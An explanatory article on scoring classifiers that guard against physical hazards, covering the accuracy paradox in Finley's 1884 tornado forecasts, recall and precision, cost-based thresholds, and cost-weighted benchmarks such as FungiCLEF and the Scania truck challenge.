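# Recall, balanced accuracy and macro scores for classifiers that guard against physical hazards

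## What do accuracy, recall and precision measure, and how can a useless classifier score well?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. It might label a photograph of a mushroom "edible" or "poisonous", or a radar image of a storm "tornado" or "no tornado". Some classes are hazardous, meaning that their members can cause physical harm if somebody mistakes them for something harmless. A classifier that guards against a hazard can make two kinds of error. A miss (or false negative) is a hazardous item classified as harmless, and a false alarm (or false positive) is a harmless item classified as hazardous.

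Designers test a classifier on items whose true class they already know. Accuracy is the share of these items that it classifies correctly. When a hazard is rare, a classifier that never detects it can still have an accuracy close to 100%, so designers usually report two other measures as well. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

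Most classifiers estimate the probability that an item is hazardous and raise an alarm if that probability is above a threshold. Accuracy, recall and precision all change when the threshold changes, as Google points out in its online machine learning course, so any one figure describes a classifier at one threshold.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard worked example is older than computers. In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes the scheme. Each forecast stated that conditions in a district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next several hours, and Finley scored these as "tornado" and "no tornado". Finley worked from weather maps and had no program, but the bookkeeping is the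 same as for a classifier with two classes. One item is one district over one forecast period. Over March, April and May the results were these:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A table like this, called a confusion matrix, shows how many items from each true class the classifier put into each predicted class. All the basic measures are ratios of its cells. Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to the class of interest. It depends only on the bottom row, so the forecaster does not affect it.

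| Measure | Formula | Finley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | (hits + misses) / all items | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all items | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | hits / (hits + misses) | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| Specificity | correct negatives / (correct negatives + false alarms) | 2,680 / 2,752 = 97.4% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
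| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 28 / 100 = 28.0% |

Recall and precision divide the same 28 hits by different totals. Someone who wants to know how likely the next tornado is to come with a warning needs the recall, which is a little over one half. Once a warning has been issued, the chance that a tornado is coming is given by the precision, a little over one quarter.

The false alarm rate is easy to misread because it can be low even when most alarms are false. Finley raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado, yet 72% of his alarms were false, because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado and only 51 tornadoes. Meteorologists call the 72% the "false alarm ratio", which is one minus precision and differs from the false alarm rate.

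A confusion matrix is only as accurate as the record of what happened. Finley relied on a little over 800 reporting stations and admitted that their reports were incomplete. If nobody saw a tornado, the table counted a correct forecast of it as a false alarm and a failure to forecast it as a correct negative. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen also objected that a tornado just outside the district Finley had named counted twice against the forecast, as a false alarm in the named district and a miss in the neighboring one.

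### How never predicting a tornado scores 98.2%

A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been wrong on the 51 occasions when a tornado came and right on the other 2,752, for an accuracy of 98.2%. Finley, who caught more than half of the tornadoes, scored 96.6%.

Finley's article came out in July 1884, and on 15 August the journal *Science* printed a letter about it signed only "G." *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes the letter's claim that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right about 95% of the time. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same argument at length, in a passage that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed progress, but that it was a fallacy to pool predictions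 of a rare event with predictions of its absence as though the two were equally difficult. Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct negatives and dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 28 out of 123, or 23%. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce followed in November with a score that subtracts the false alarm rate from the recall, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered another in December. Murphy documents how later writers reinvented several of these measures under new names.

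The name "accuracy paradox" is much younger than the argument; the earliest use that Ebert and Milne cite dates from 2007. It seems paradoxical that the better forecaster gets the lower accuracy score. Finley was better in the sense that his tornado forecasts came true far more often than random ones would have. If he had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, fewer than two would have come true on average. In fact 28 did, about 15 times as many.

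Finley's forecasts differ from the rival's in the 100 cases where he predicted a tornado. He was right in 28 of them and wrong in 72, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts overall, 2,708 against the rival's 2,752. In general, a classifier is more accurate than the rule "never raise an alarm" only if more than half of its alarms are right, that is, if its precision exceeds 50%, which is a stricter standard than most people would set for a smoke detector.

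Prevalence explains why recall has so little influence on the result. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as a weighted mean:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For Finley this is 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.966, so recall has a weight of less than 2%. If Finley had forecast all 51 tornadoes with the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%, and the rival who forecast none would still have scored higher.

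If Finley's recall and specificity are held fixed, his accuracy relative to the rival's depends on the prevalence of tornadoes. The rival has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the rival's accuracy is one minus the prevalence. The two forecasters are equally accurate when tornadoes occur on about 4.5% of occasions, and at 10% Finley would score 93.1% against the rival's 90.0%. (This assumes that Finley's recall and specificity would have been the same in a stormier country, which nobody can know.) The low rank in 1884 therefore came from the scarcity of tornadoes and the number of false alarms, and it is weak evidence about whether Finley could tell a dangerous day from a quiet one.

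The same thing still happens with modern equipment. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (2024) introduces TorNet, a collection of about 200,000 radar samples, and tests several detectors on a held-out part of it. Always answering "no tornado" gives an accuracy of 93.7%. An algorithm that the US weather service runs on its radars gets 92.6%, and the best neural network gets 95.0% at the threshold that maximizes its accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, the weather service's algorithm is worse than always answering "no tornado", and the neural network is only slightly better.

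Recall exposes a classifier that never raises an alarm, because its recall is exactly zero. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a 2026 paper on predicting rare events, names precision instead. That doesn't quite work, because the classifier's precision is zero divided by zero, which Baygin and colleagues list as undefined.

Accuracy is still a correct measure of how often the forecasts were right, with every right answer counting the same. In 1888, Doolittle granted that Finley had "correctly computed" the percentage but called the result a striking illustration of how worthless such percentages are. That is too harsh as a general verdict, because accuracy is a useful rough measure of quality when the classes are about equally common. Google recommends it for that purpose but advises against it for imbalanced data. The people in Finley's 18 districts,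 however, needed to know something other than how often the forecasts were right, and they couldn't learn it from his 96.6% accuracy.

### Lowering the threshold

If recall is too low, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Every item that was above the old threshold is also above the new one, so the classifier keeps all its hits and may gain more. It also keeps all its false alarms, and may gain more of those. Baygin and colleagues give an example with an artificial test set of 2,000 cases, 200 of them positive. Reading "positive" as "hazardous", their rates correspond to these counts:

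| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 164 | 36 | 108 | 82% | 60% | 92.8% |
| 0.28 | 190 | 10 | 348 | 95% | 35% | 82.1% |

The lower threshold catches 26 more hazardous items and raises 240 more false alarms, roughly nine for each additional catch. Accuracy falls by more than ten points, to below the 90% that a classifier would get here by never raising an alarm. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from the table.

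Setting the threshold to either extreme makes a classifier useless. At 1 it never raises an alarm, like the rival forecaster of 1884 who never predicted a tornado. At 0 it always raises one, so its recall is 100%. On Finley's data, a forecaster who always predicted a tornado would have missed none, with a precision of 1.8%. Recall on its own is therefore as easy to inflate as accuracy, and a recall figure means little without the number of false alarms.

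US tornado warnings illustrate the effect of changing a threshold. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers the warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown rose from about a quarter in 1986 to 70% in 2011, while the share of warnings that were false slowly declined. A lower threshold alone would normally have increased false warnings, so the forecasting itself must have improved. In 2012 both shares dropped, and the share of tornadoes with advance warning was about 50% from 2013 to 2016. Brooks and Correia see an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms, which amounts to a higher threshold. The default duration of a warning also became shorter in 2012, which may have contributed. Changes in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes account for less than a tenth of the decline in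 advance warnings. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak.

The pattern seems to have lasted. *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a review by the US non-profit research institute IDA, found that the weather service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its detection goal.

### Hazardous and rare are different things

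Tornadoes are both dangerous and uncommon, but a class can be uncommon without being dangerous. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other class. The classifier is usually right when it outputs "truck", but it misses the great majority of trucks and labels most of those as automobiles. The overall accuracy does not show this. Recall for trucks is low because they are scarce in the training set, but labelling a picture of a truck "automobile" harms nobody.

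Hazardous items can also be the majority. At a depot that takes in only discarded electronics, most items might well contain a lithium battery, which can catch fire when crushed. A classifier that never raised an alarm there would have low accuracy, and nobody would mistake it for a useful one. The batteries would be just as dangerous as those in a household bin, where they are one item in a thousand.

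How rare a hazard is in the test data depends on which cases were selected, so it can change even when the hazard doesn't. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* scores its detectors on three versions of the test data, which contain the same tornadoes but different selections of harmless storms. Tornadoes make up 6.3% of the first version, 9.6% of the second and 15.7% of the third, all far higher than in a forecaster's daily work. The operational radar algorithm is less accurate than always answering "no tornado" on the first and third versions, but more accurate on the second (92.7% against 90.4%). The second version leaves out the storms that had misled human forecasters into issuing a warning, so its harmless storms are easier to classify as well as fewer.

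A class is hazardous because of the harm that follows when one of its members is treated as safe. As a result, a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast. Nichols, a contemporary of Finley, made this point in 1890 in a passage that Murphy quotes.

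## Why does a missed hazard count for more than a false alarm?

The usual argument is that a miss can injure or kill somebody, and the harm is often permanent. A false alarm usually leads to a second look, which corrects the error but takes some time and causes some annoyance. By this reasoning, a designer should accept a good many false alarms to avoid one miss.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give two examples of a miss doing more harm than a false alarm. A patient whose cancer goes undetected may die because treatment comes too late, and letting a bomb onto a plane is far worse than searching an innocent passenger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to pain, vomiting and panic, which often occur when there is no danger. Nesse argues that this happens because these responses do little harm, while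 failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic.

Neither premise is true of every hazard, though.

### Harmless misses and dangerous false alarms

Many misses do no harm, but a miss still counts for more than a false alarm if it does more harm on average. A walker may photograph a poisonous mushroom that a classifier calls edible and then leave it in the ground, and a battery that a waste scanner misses may never get crushed. If one missed battery in a hundred starts a fire, the average miss does a hundredth of the harm of a fire, which may still be far more than the harm of pulling a harmless item off the belt.

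False alarms are harder to generalize about, because the harm they do depends on how people or machines respond. For example, Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports a state inspector general's findings about Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns in school security footage, in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached schools over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. So a false alarm usually led to nothing more than a second look.

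On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student who had been eating chips outside Kenwood High School. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer anyway, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The 16-year-old told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the chip bag. The false alarm exposed him to the kind of danger the system is meant to prevent, even though officials had cancelled the alert within two minutes.

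A miss by the same system may have done more harm. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that the software was running and did not detect the gun before the first shots. No court has confirmed the allegation.

A false alarm can be most dangerous when a machine acts on it without waiting for a person. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and responds to a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid pacing or an electric shock. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarizes a trial with 1,500 patients that compared several settings. Some devices treated any rhythm from 170 beats per minute upwards, which was the conventional setting, and others only from 200. The results for these two groups were:

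| | From 170 beats | From 200 beats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who received inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% |
| Patients who received appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The higher setting avoided most of the false alarms and left more real arrhythmias untreated, yet fewer patients died. Many of the slower arrhythmias apparently stop by themselves, so these misses do little harm, while unnecessary treatment may have been harmful. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two groups had only about 50 deaths between them and the data are compatible with anything from a 15% to a 76% reduction in the death rate. The American College of Cardiology treats the finding as a hypothesis for further study.

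The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, although its anti-stall system followed fixed rules and was not a trained classifier. Its crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, faulty data from a single sensor repeatedly made the system push the nose down, and the pilots could not pull out of the dives, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* also blames management, weak oversight and wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, so the false alarm was one cause among several.

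A designer can often make false alarms less harmful by changing what an alarm triggers. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that a system's possible decisions need not match the classes. A program that examines brain scans for tumours might choose between surgery, sending the patient home and doing more tests. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to more tests than if it leads straight to surgery. Where no intermediate step exists, a false alarm can do as much harm as a miss or more, and the argument for favouring recall weakens or reverses.

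### The cost matrix and expected cost

"A miss is worse" is too vague to build a classifier on, since the designer also has to decide how much worse. A cost matrix records the answer. It is a table that gives a cost for each pairing of predicted class and true class:

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 0 | c_FA |
| No alarm | c_miss | 0 |

Here c_FA is the cost of a false alarm and c_miss is the cost of a miss, each measured as the extra cost compared with the right decision for the same item. The unit need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

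The expected cost of a classifier is its average cost per item. With two classes, it is

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − recall) × c_miss + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × c_FA

Prevalence is a separate factor in this formula, so Ferrer recommends setting it to the value expected in actual use, which may differ from the value in the test data.

Finley's tornado forecasts, with their 23 misses and 72 false alarms, show how much the costs matter. If a false alarm costs 1, the total costs for Finley and for forecasters who never or always predicted a tornado are:

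| Cost of a miss | Finley | Never "tornado" | Always "tornado" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 | 2,752 |
| 100 | 2,372 | 5,100 | 2,752 |

In the top row every error counts as 1, so the total is the number of errors. Dividing Finley's 95 errors by the 2,803 forecasts gives 3.4%, which is one minus his accuracy of 96.6%. Ferrer shows that accuracy is always one minus the expected cost when every error counts as 1. Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy is therefore assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

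If a miss and a false alarm count equally, never predicting a tornado is better than Finley's method. Ling and Sheng say the same of rare classes generally, since most of the original learning algorithms minimize the number of errors, and if that is the goal, calling everything harmless is often right. Compared with never predicting a tornado, Finley's method has 72 more false alarms and 28 fewer misses, so it is better once a miss counts more than about 2.6 times as much as a false alarm (72 divided by 28). Above a ratio of about 117, predicting a tornado every time is better still.

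### From costs to a threshold

The same costs determine when a classifier should raise an alarm. Suppose it estimates that an item is hazardous with probability p, and suppose that the estimate can be trusted, which a designer has to check separately. There are two options:

- An alarm is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA.
- Staying silent is a mistake only if the item is hazardous, so its expected cost is p × c_miss.

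The alarm is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_miss

Adding p × c_FA to both sides gives

c_FA < p × (c_FA + c_miss)

and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If p is exactly at the threshold, both options cost the same. Multiplying both costs by the same number changes nothing, so only their ratio matters:

| How many times worse a miss is | Threshold |
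| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |

When a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the classifier should raise an alarm at a probability of just 1%. Suppose 100 mushrooms each have a 5% chance of being poisonous, and count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100. Calling all of them edible leads to about 5 misses, for a total of 500. Calling all of them poisonous leads to about 95 false alarms, for a total of 95. It is therefore much better to throw them all away, even though each one is probably fine to eat. For Elkan, the essence of this approach is that it can be best to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable.

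Nesse's version of the rule looks slightly different but agrees with the formula above. Someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack loses 10,000, so Nesse concludes that running is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1/100. Because running uses 100 calories even when there is a lion, a miss loses only 9,900 more than the right decision. With that figure, the formula also gives a threshold of 100 / (100 + 9,900) = 1/100. Using the full 10,000 for a miss would give 1/101.

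Nesse's claim that 99% of such responses will be false alarms is right only for noises exactly at the threshold. Some noises are much more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower.

### More than two classes

Many hazard classifiers distinguish several classes, and some confusions between them are worse than others. The same rule applies if each kind of confusion has its own penalty. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies the probability of every true class by the penalty for giving that answer when that class is the true one, then adds up the results. It picks the answer with the lowest total. In the notation of LMU Munich's lecture slides *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, C(j, k) is the penalty for answering j when the truth is k, and the classifier picks the j that minimizes the sum of p(k) × C(j, k) over all k. If every error has a penalty of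 1, the classifier picks the most probable class.

Suppose a child has swallowed a piece of mushroom, and a classifier gives a 90% probability that it is harmless, 8% that it will upset the stomach and 2% that it is deadly. A label of "harmless" means doing nothing, "upsetting" means watching the child at home, and "deadly" means going to hospital.

| Answer | Truly harmless (90%) | Truly upsetting (8%) | Truly deadly (2%) | Expected cost |
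| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 20.4 |
| Upsetting | 1 | 0 | 500 | 10.9 |
| Deadly | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9.6 |

The best answer is the least probable of the three, but its margin over "upsetting" is small. A somewhat higher penalty for an unnecessary trip to hospital would change which answer is best.

Elkan sets out some conditions that a cost matrix should meet. With two classes, an error must cost more than the right decision for the same item. Giving false alarms a cost of zero violates this condition, and the classifier can then minimize cost by always raising an alarm. With more classes, the classifier never needs to give an answer if another answer costs no more, whatever the true class is.

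All entries in a cost matrix must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan points to a mistake in the matrix that came with a well-known German dataset on bank loans. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same amount of money whoever the applicant was, so Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal. The matrix counts a lost profit of 1 as a cost but leaves out the same profit when the bank earns it.

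This is less serious if the matrix is only used to make decisions. Ling and Sheng show that adding a constant to a column (all the entries for one true class) leaves the best decision unchanged, and the German matrix differs from a corrected one in this way. The totals are still wrong, however. Elkan compares four good customers who all receive loans with a mixed group of four in which the bank makes every possible decision once. The bank's assets differ by 8 between the two cases, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. For a hazard classifier, zeros for correct decisions are therefore fine for setting a threshold or comparing two classifiers on the same items, but not for comparing the total harm at two sites with different numbers of hazards.

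### Can anyone put a price on harm to people?

Many people object that injuries and deaths cannot be priced. The standard reply is that the rule needs only the ratio of a miss's harm to a false alarm's, and that any threshold already implies one. Solving the formula for this ratio shows that a threshold t treats a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm.

Doctors use this to find out what patients want. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending a sample to an expert correspond to harm ratios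 from 19 down to about 2.3.

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 is also a judgment about how the two errors compare. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a paper on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, uses 0.50 as a "neutral" reference point but states that it weights both errors equally and is not a treatment recommendation. Anyone who believes that no number of false alarms can outweigh a death would have to set the threshold at 0, which would make the detector flag every item.

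This reply is correct, but it shows only that a ratio exists, not that the ratio is a good one or that anybody chose it on purpose. It also holds only if the probabilities are right. In the artificial example of the previous section, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.28 implies a ratio of about 2.6, yet each additional hazard caught came with about nine additional false alarms.

People also disagree about the right ratio, and more data will not settle it. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces the dispute about who should decide back to the 1950s. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should state the probability and leave the decision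 to others. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey can reasonably act differently on the same probability.

Karaca partly agrees with Rudner because the people who build a classifier often include the costs in its training, which affects the finished program. Elkan's advice, which is closer to Jeffrey's position, is to train the classifier without costs and then apply them to its probability estimates. Users with different priorities can then share one classifier, although somebody still has to choose a cost ratio for each use.

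Even one user may need to weigh misses against false alarms differently from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent credit card payment loses the whole amount, while refusing an honest customer costs it about $20 in annoyance. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. The bank knows the size of each payment, but the designer of a mushroom app usually can't tell whether a user is about to cook the mushroom or just wants to know its name. A miss is far more serious if the user is about to cook it.

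The man deciding about a biopsy would bear the harm of either error himself, so his ratio has special authority. The people who set the ratio for a hazard detector rarely bear both harms. In Karaca's main example, a bank that grants loans, the ratio reflects the bank's attitude to risk, and the applicants it wrongly rejects have no say in it. At Kenwood High School, students were exposed both to any gun the system might miss and to the police response to a false alarm, but the company and the school district decided how the system would operate. In November 2026 four of the students sued. Among other things, they want a court to stop the district and the police from using Omnilert until adequate verification procedures and training are in place.

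## What happens when the danger is written into the score?

The organizers of a public benchmark set the relative weight of misses and false alarms for every entrant. They give all teams the same data and rank the classifiers by a single score, usually accuracy or something similar. A few benchmarks instead give dangerous errors more weight. Their results show how designers respond when misses are heavily penalized and, where the organizers have published enough detail, whether different weights would have changed the winner.

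### Poisonous mushrooms at a hundred to one

FungiCLEF is a yearly competition to identify fungi from photographs. Most of the photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public submit finds and experts confirm the species. In 2023 the organizers introduced separate penalties for confusing edible and poisonous species. On the task page, ImageCLEF's *FungiCLEF 2023* (2023), they told teams to minimize "the danger to human life".

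For the 2024 edition, which Picek, Šulc and Matas describe in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (2024), teams could train on 177,170 observations of 1,604 species. An observation is one or more photographs of the same specimen, with notes on its habitat, location and date. The test set had 22,412 observations, and nearly half of its 1,398 species did not occur in the training data. For those the right answer was "unknown". The organizers computed three scores, all of them better when lower:

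- The plain error is the share of observations with the wrong species.
- The poison cost is an average per observation. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 100, calling an edible one poisonous costs 1, and all other answers are free.
- The sum of the two decided the official ranking.

Three different teams won:

| Team | Plain error | Poison cost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jack-etheredge | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
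| upupup | 0.377 | 0.072 | 0.513 |
| IES | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.362 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.500 | 0.651 | 1.153 |

A team could enter a different submission for each score, so the first two columns need not add up to the third. The team jack-etheredge achieved a plain error of 0.240 and a poison cost of 0.082, which add up to 0.322, but its best sum was 0.407, so the two scores evidently came from different classifiers.

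A poison penalty of 0.072 means at most about seven missed poisonous mushrooms per 10,000 observations. A program that called every mushroom poisonous would score just under 1, because each edible mushroom would add a penalty of 1. The DS@GT team did worse, scoring 1.604, but it had technical trouble with its submission and did far better after the deadline.

The sum is a little less lopsided than the poison cost. Calling an edible mushroom poisonous also means naming the wrong species, so that error adds 2 to the sum, while the opposite error adds 101, about 50 times as much.

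### How the leading teams avoided misses

IES won with a rule that Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024) explain in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. Their classifier gives every species a confidence and would normally answer with the species that has the highest. Under the rule, it answers with the most likely poisonous species if that species' confidence is above the highest confidence divided by some factor. For example, if the factor is 10 and the top species is edible with 60% confidence, the classifier answers with the most likely poisonous species if its confidence is above 6%.

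The team tried several factors on validation data, which are separate from the test data:

| Factor | Plain error | Poison cost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No re-ranking | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

A factor of 10 cut the poison cost by more than half and raised the plain error by only 0.6 percentage points. At 20, there were enough false alarms to raise the poison cost again, even though each counted only a hundredth as much as a miss. IES used 13 in the end.

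If the confidences were true probabilities and the choice were between only two species, the best factor would be about 100 for the poison cost and 50 for the sum. The actual optimum was much lower, which suggests that the confidences were not accurate enough to support such a large factor, though the other 1,602 species complicate the comparison.

Answering "unknown" is also risky, because the organizers count unknown species as edible. The team therefore required much more uncertainty before the classifier could answer "unknown" instead of naming a poisonous species.

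Some of the improvement came without extra errors elsewhere. When Wolf and colleagues also trained the classifier to recognize a mushroom's genus, the group of related species it belongs to, the penalty for poison errors fell from 0.220 to 0.181 and the plain error fell slightly. They think this worked because most genera contain only edible species. Adding the notes on habitat, place and date also lowered both scores.

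The team upupup, which had the lowest poison cost, went further in trading one error for the other. *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team merged all 49 poisonous species into one class and answered "poisonous" whenever that class had a probability above 1%. The formula in the previous section gives almost exactly the same threshold for a ratio of 100. On validation data, lowering the threshold from 20% to 1% reduced the poison cost from 0.258 to 0.123. The team tried nothing below 1%, so the best value may be lower. Adding the threshold to their system raised the plain error from 0.381 to 0.395.

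### Would other costs have produced other winners?

For the 2024 mushrooms, the answer depends on how much the poison cost counts beside the plain error. Tan and colleagues list both scores for each team, apparently from a single submission:

| Team | Plain error | Poison cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IES | 0.3107 | 0.0904 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.2436 | 0.1629 |
| upupup | 0.3898 | 0.0718 |

On these figures, IES leads by less than 0.006. Jack-etheredge would be first if the poison cost counted 10% less, and upupup would be first if it counted more than about four times as much. The official winning submission from IES scored 0.362 and had a safer lead. The figure for upupup is uncertain because its two scores add up to 0.462, but the organizers list 0.513.

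The 2023 results allow a test of the ratio itself, because Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, give the rate of each confusion:

| Team | Plain error | Poisonous called edible | Edible called poisonous | Poison cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meng18 | 0.249 | 5.31% | 2.05% | 0.153 |
| stefanwolf | 0.417 | 6.73% | 2.56% | 0.194 |
| word2vector | 0.380 | 9.73% | 2.48% | 0.268 |
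| SSSAMMMM | 0.467 | 15.49% | 2.36% | 0.412 |

These numbers are consistent only if about 2.5% of the 45,021 observations were poisonous. meng18 therefore had roughly 60 misses and 900 false alarms, and the misses account for nearly nine tenths of its poison cost.

The team meng18 would have come first at any ratio, because it had the lowest rate of both errors. On the poison cost alone, the order of all four teams is the same for any ratio above about 1, so the choice of 100 made no difference. The choice did affect second place in the sum, where stefanwolf beat word2vector. The latter was better at naming species and would have come second with a ratio below about 50.

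A competition with truck data is a clearer case of the costs deciding the winner. In 2016 the truck maker Scania released data on the air pressure system that its trucks use for braking and changing gear. The task was to tell trucks with a failure in one component of this system from trucks with some other failure. The training set had 59,000 trucks of the second kind and 1,000 of the first, and the test set had 16,000 trucks. An unnecessary check by a mechanic cost 10 and a missed fault cost 500. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *APS Failure at Scania Trucks* (2016) lists the errors of the top three entries:

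| Entry | Needless checks | Missed faults | All errors | Official cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa and Nascimento | 542 | 9 | 551 | 9,920 |
| Gondek, Hafner and Sampson | 490 | 12 | 502 | 10,900 |
| Garnaik and colleagues | 398 | 15 | 413 | 11,480 |

Ranking these entries by accuracy would reverse their order. The winners, Costa and Nascimento, made 144 more needless checks than the third entry and caught six more faults, which is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than 24 times as much as a check. The official ratio is 50. Even so, two more missed faults would have put them behind the second entry.

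### What the costs of a snakebite stand for

SnakeCLEF, a sister competition, asks for the species of a snake from photographs and its location. The data cover 1,784 species, about half of those known. The score assumes that somebody has been bitten and that a doctor treats the bite according to the classifier's answer. ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023* (2023) sets these costs for a wrong species:

| True species | Answer | Cost | What would follow |
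| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | Another harmless species | 1 | No treatment, which is correct |
| Harmless | Venomous | 2 | Antivenom for a patient who doesn't need it |
| Venomous | Another venomous species | 2 | Antivenom, possibly the wrong one |
| Venomous | Harmless | 5 | No antivenom for a patient who needs it |

The organizers simplified the medicine by assuming that one antivenom works against every venomous snake and does a healthy person no serious harm. With such an antivenom, confusing two venomous species would not affect treatment, so the penalty of 2 for that error must reflect something else, such as getting the name wrong. In footnotes to *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues (2023) explain that there are hundreds of antivenoms, that the right one isn't always available, and that unnecessary treatment can cause a severe allergic reaction or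 death. They add that harm from withheld treatment is more common. Realistic penalties would probably be higher for both of the errors that now carry a penalty of 2.

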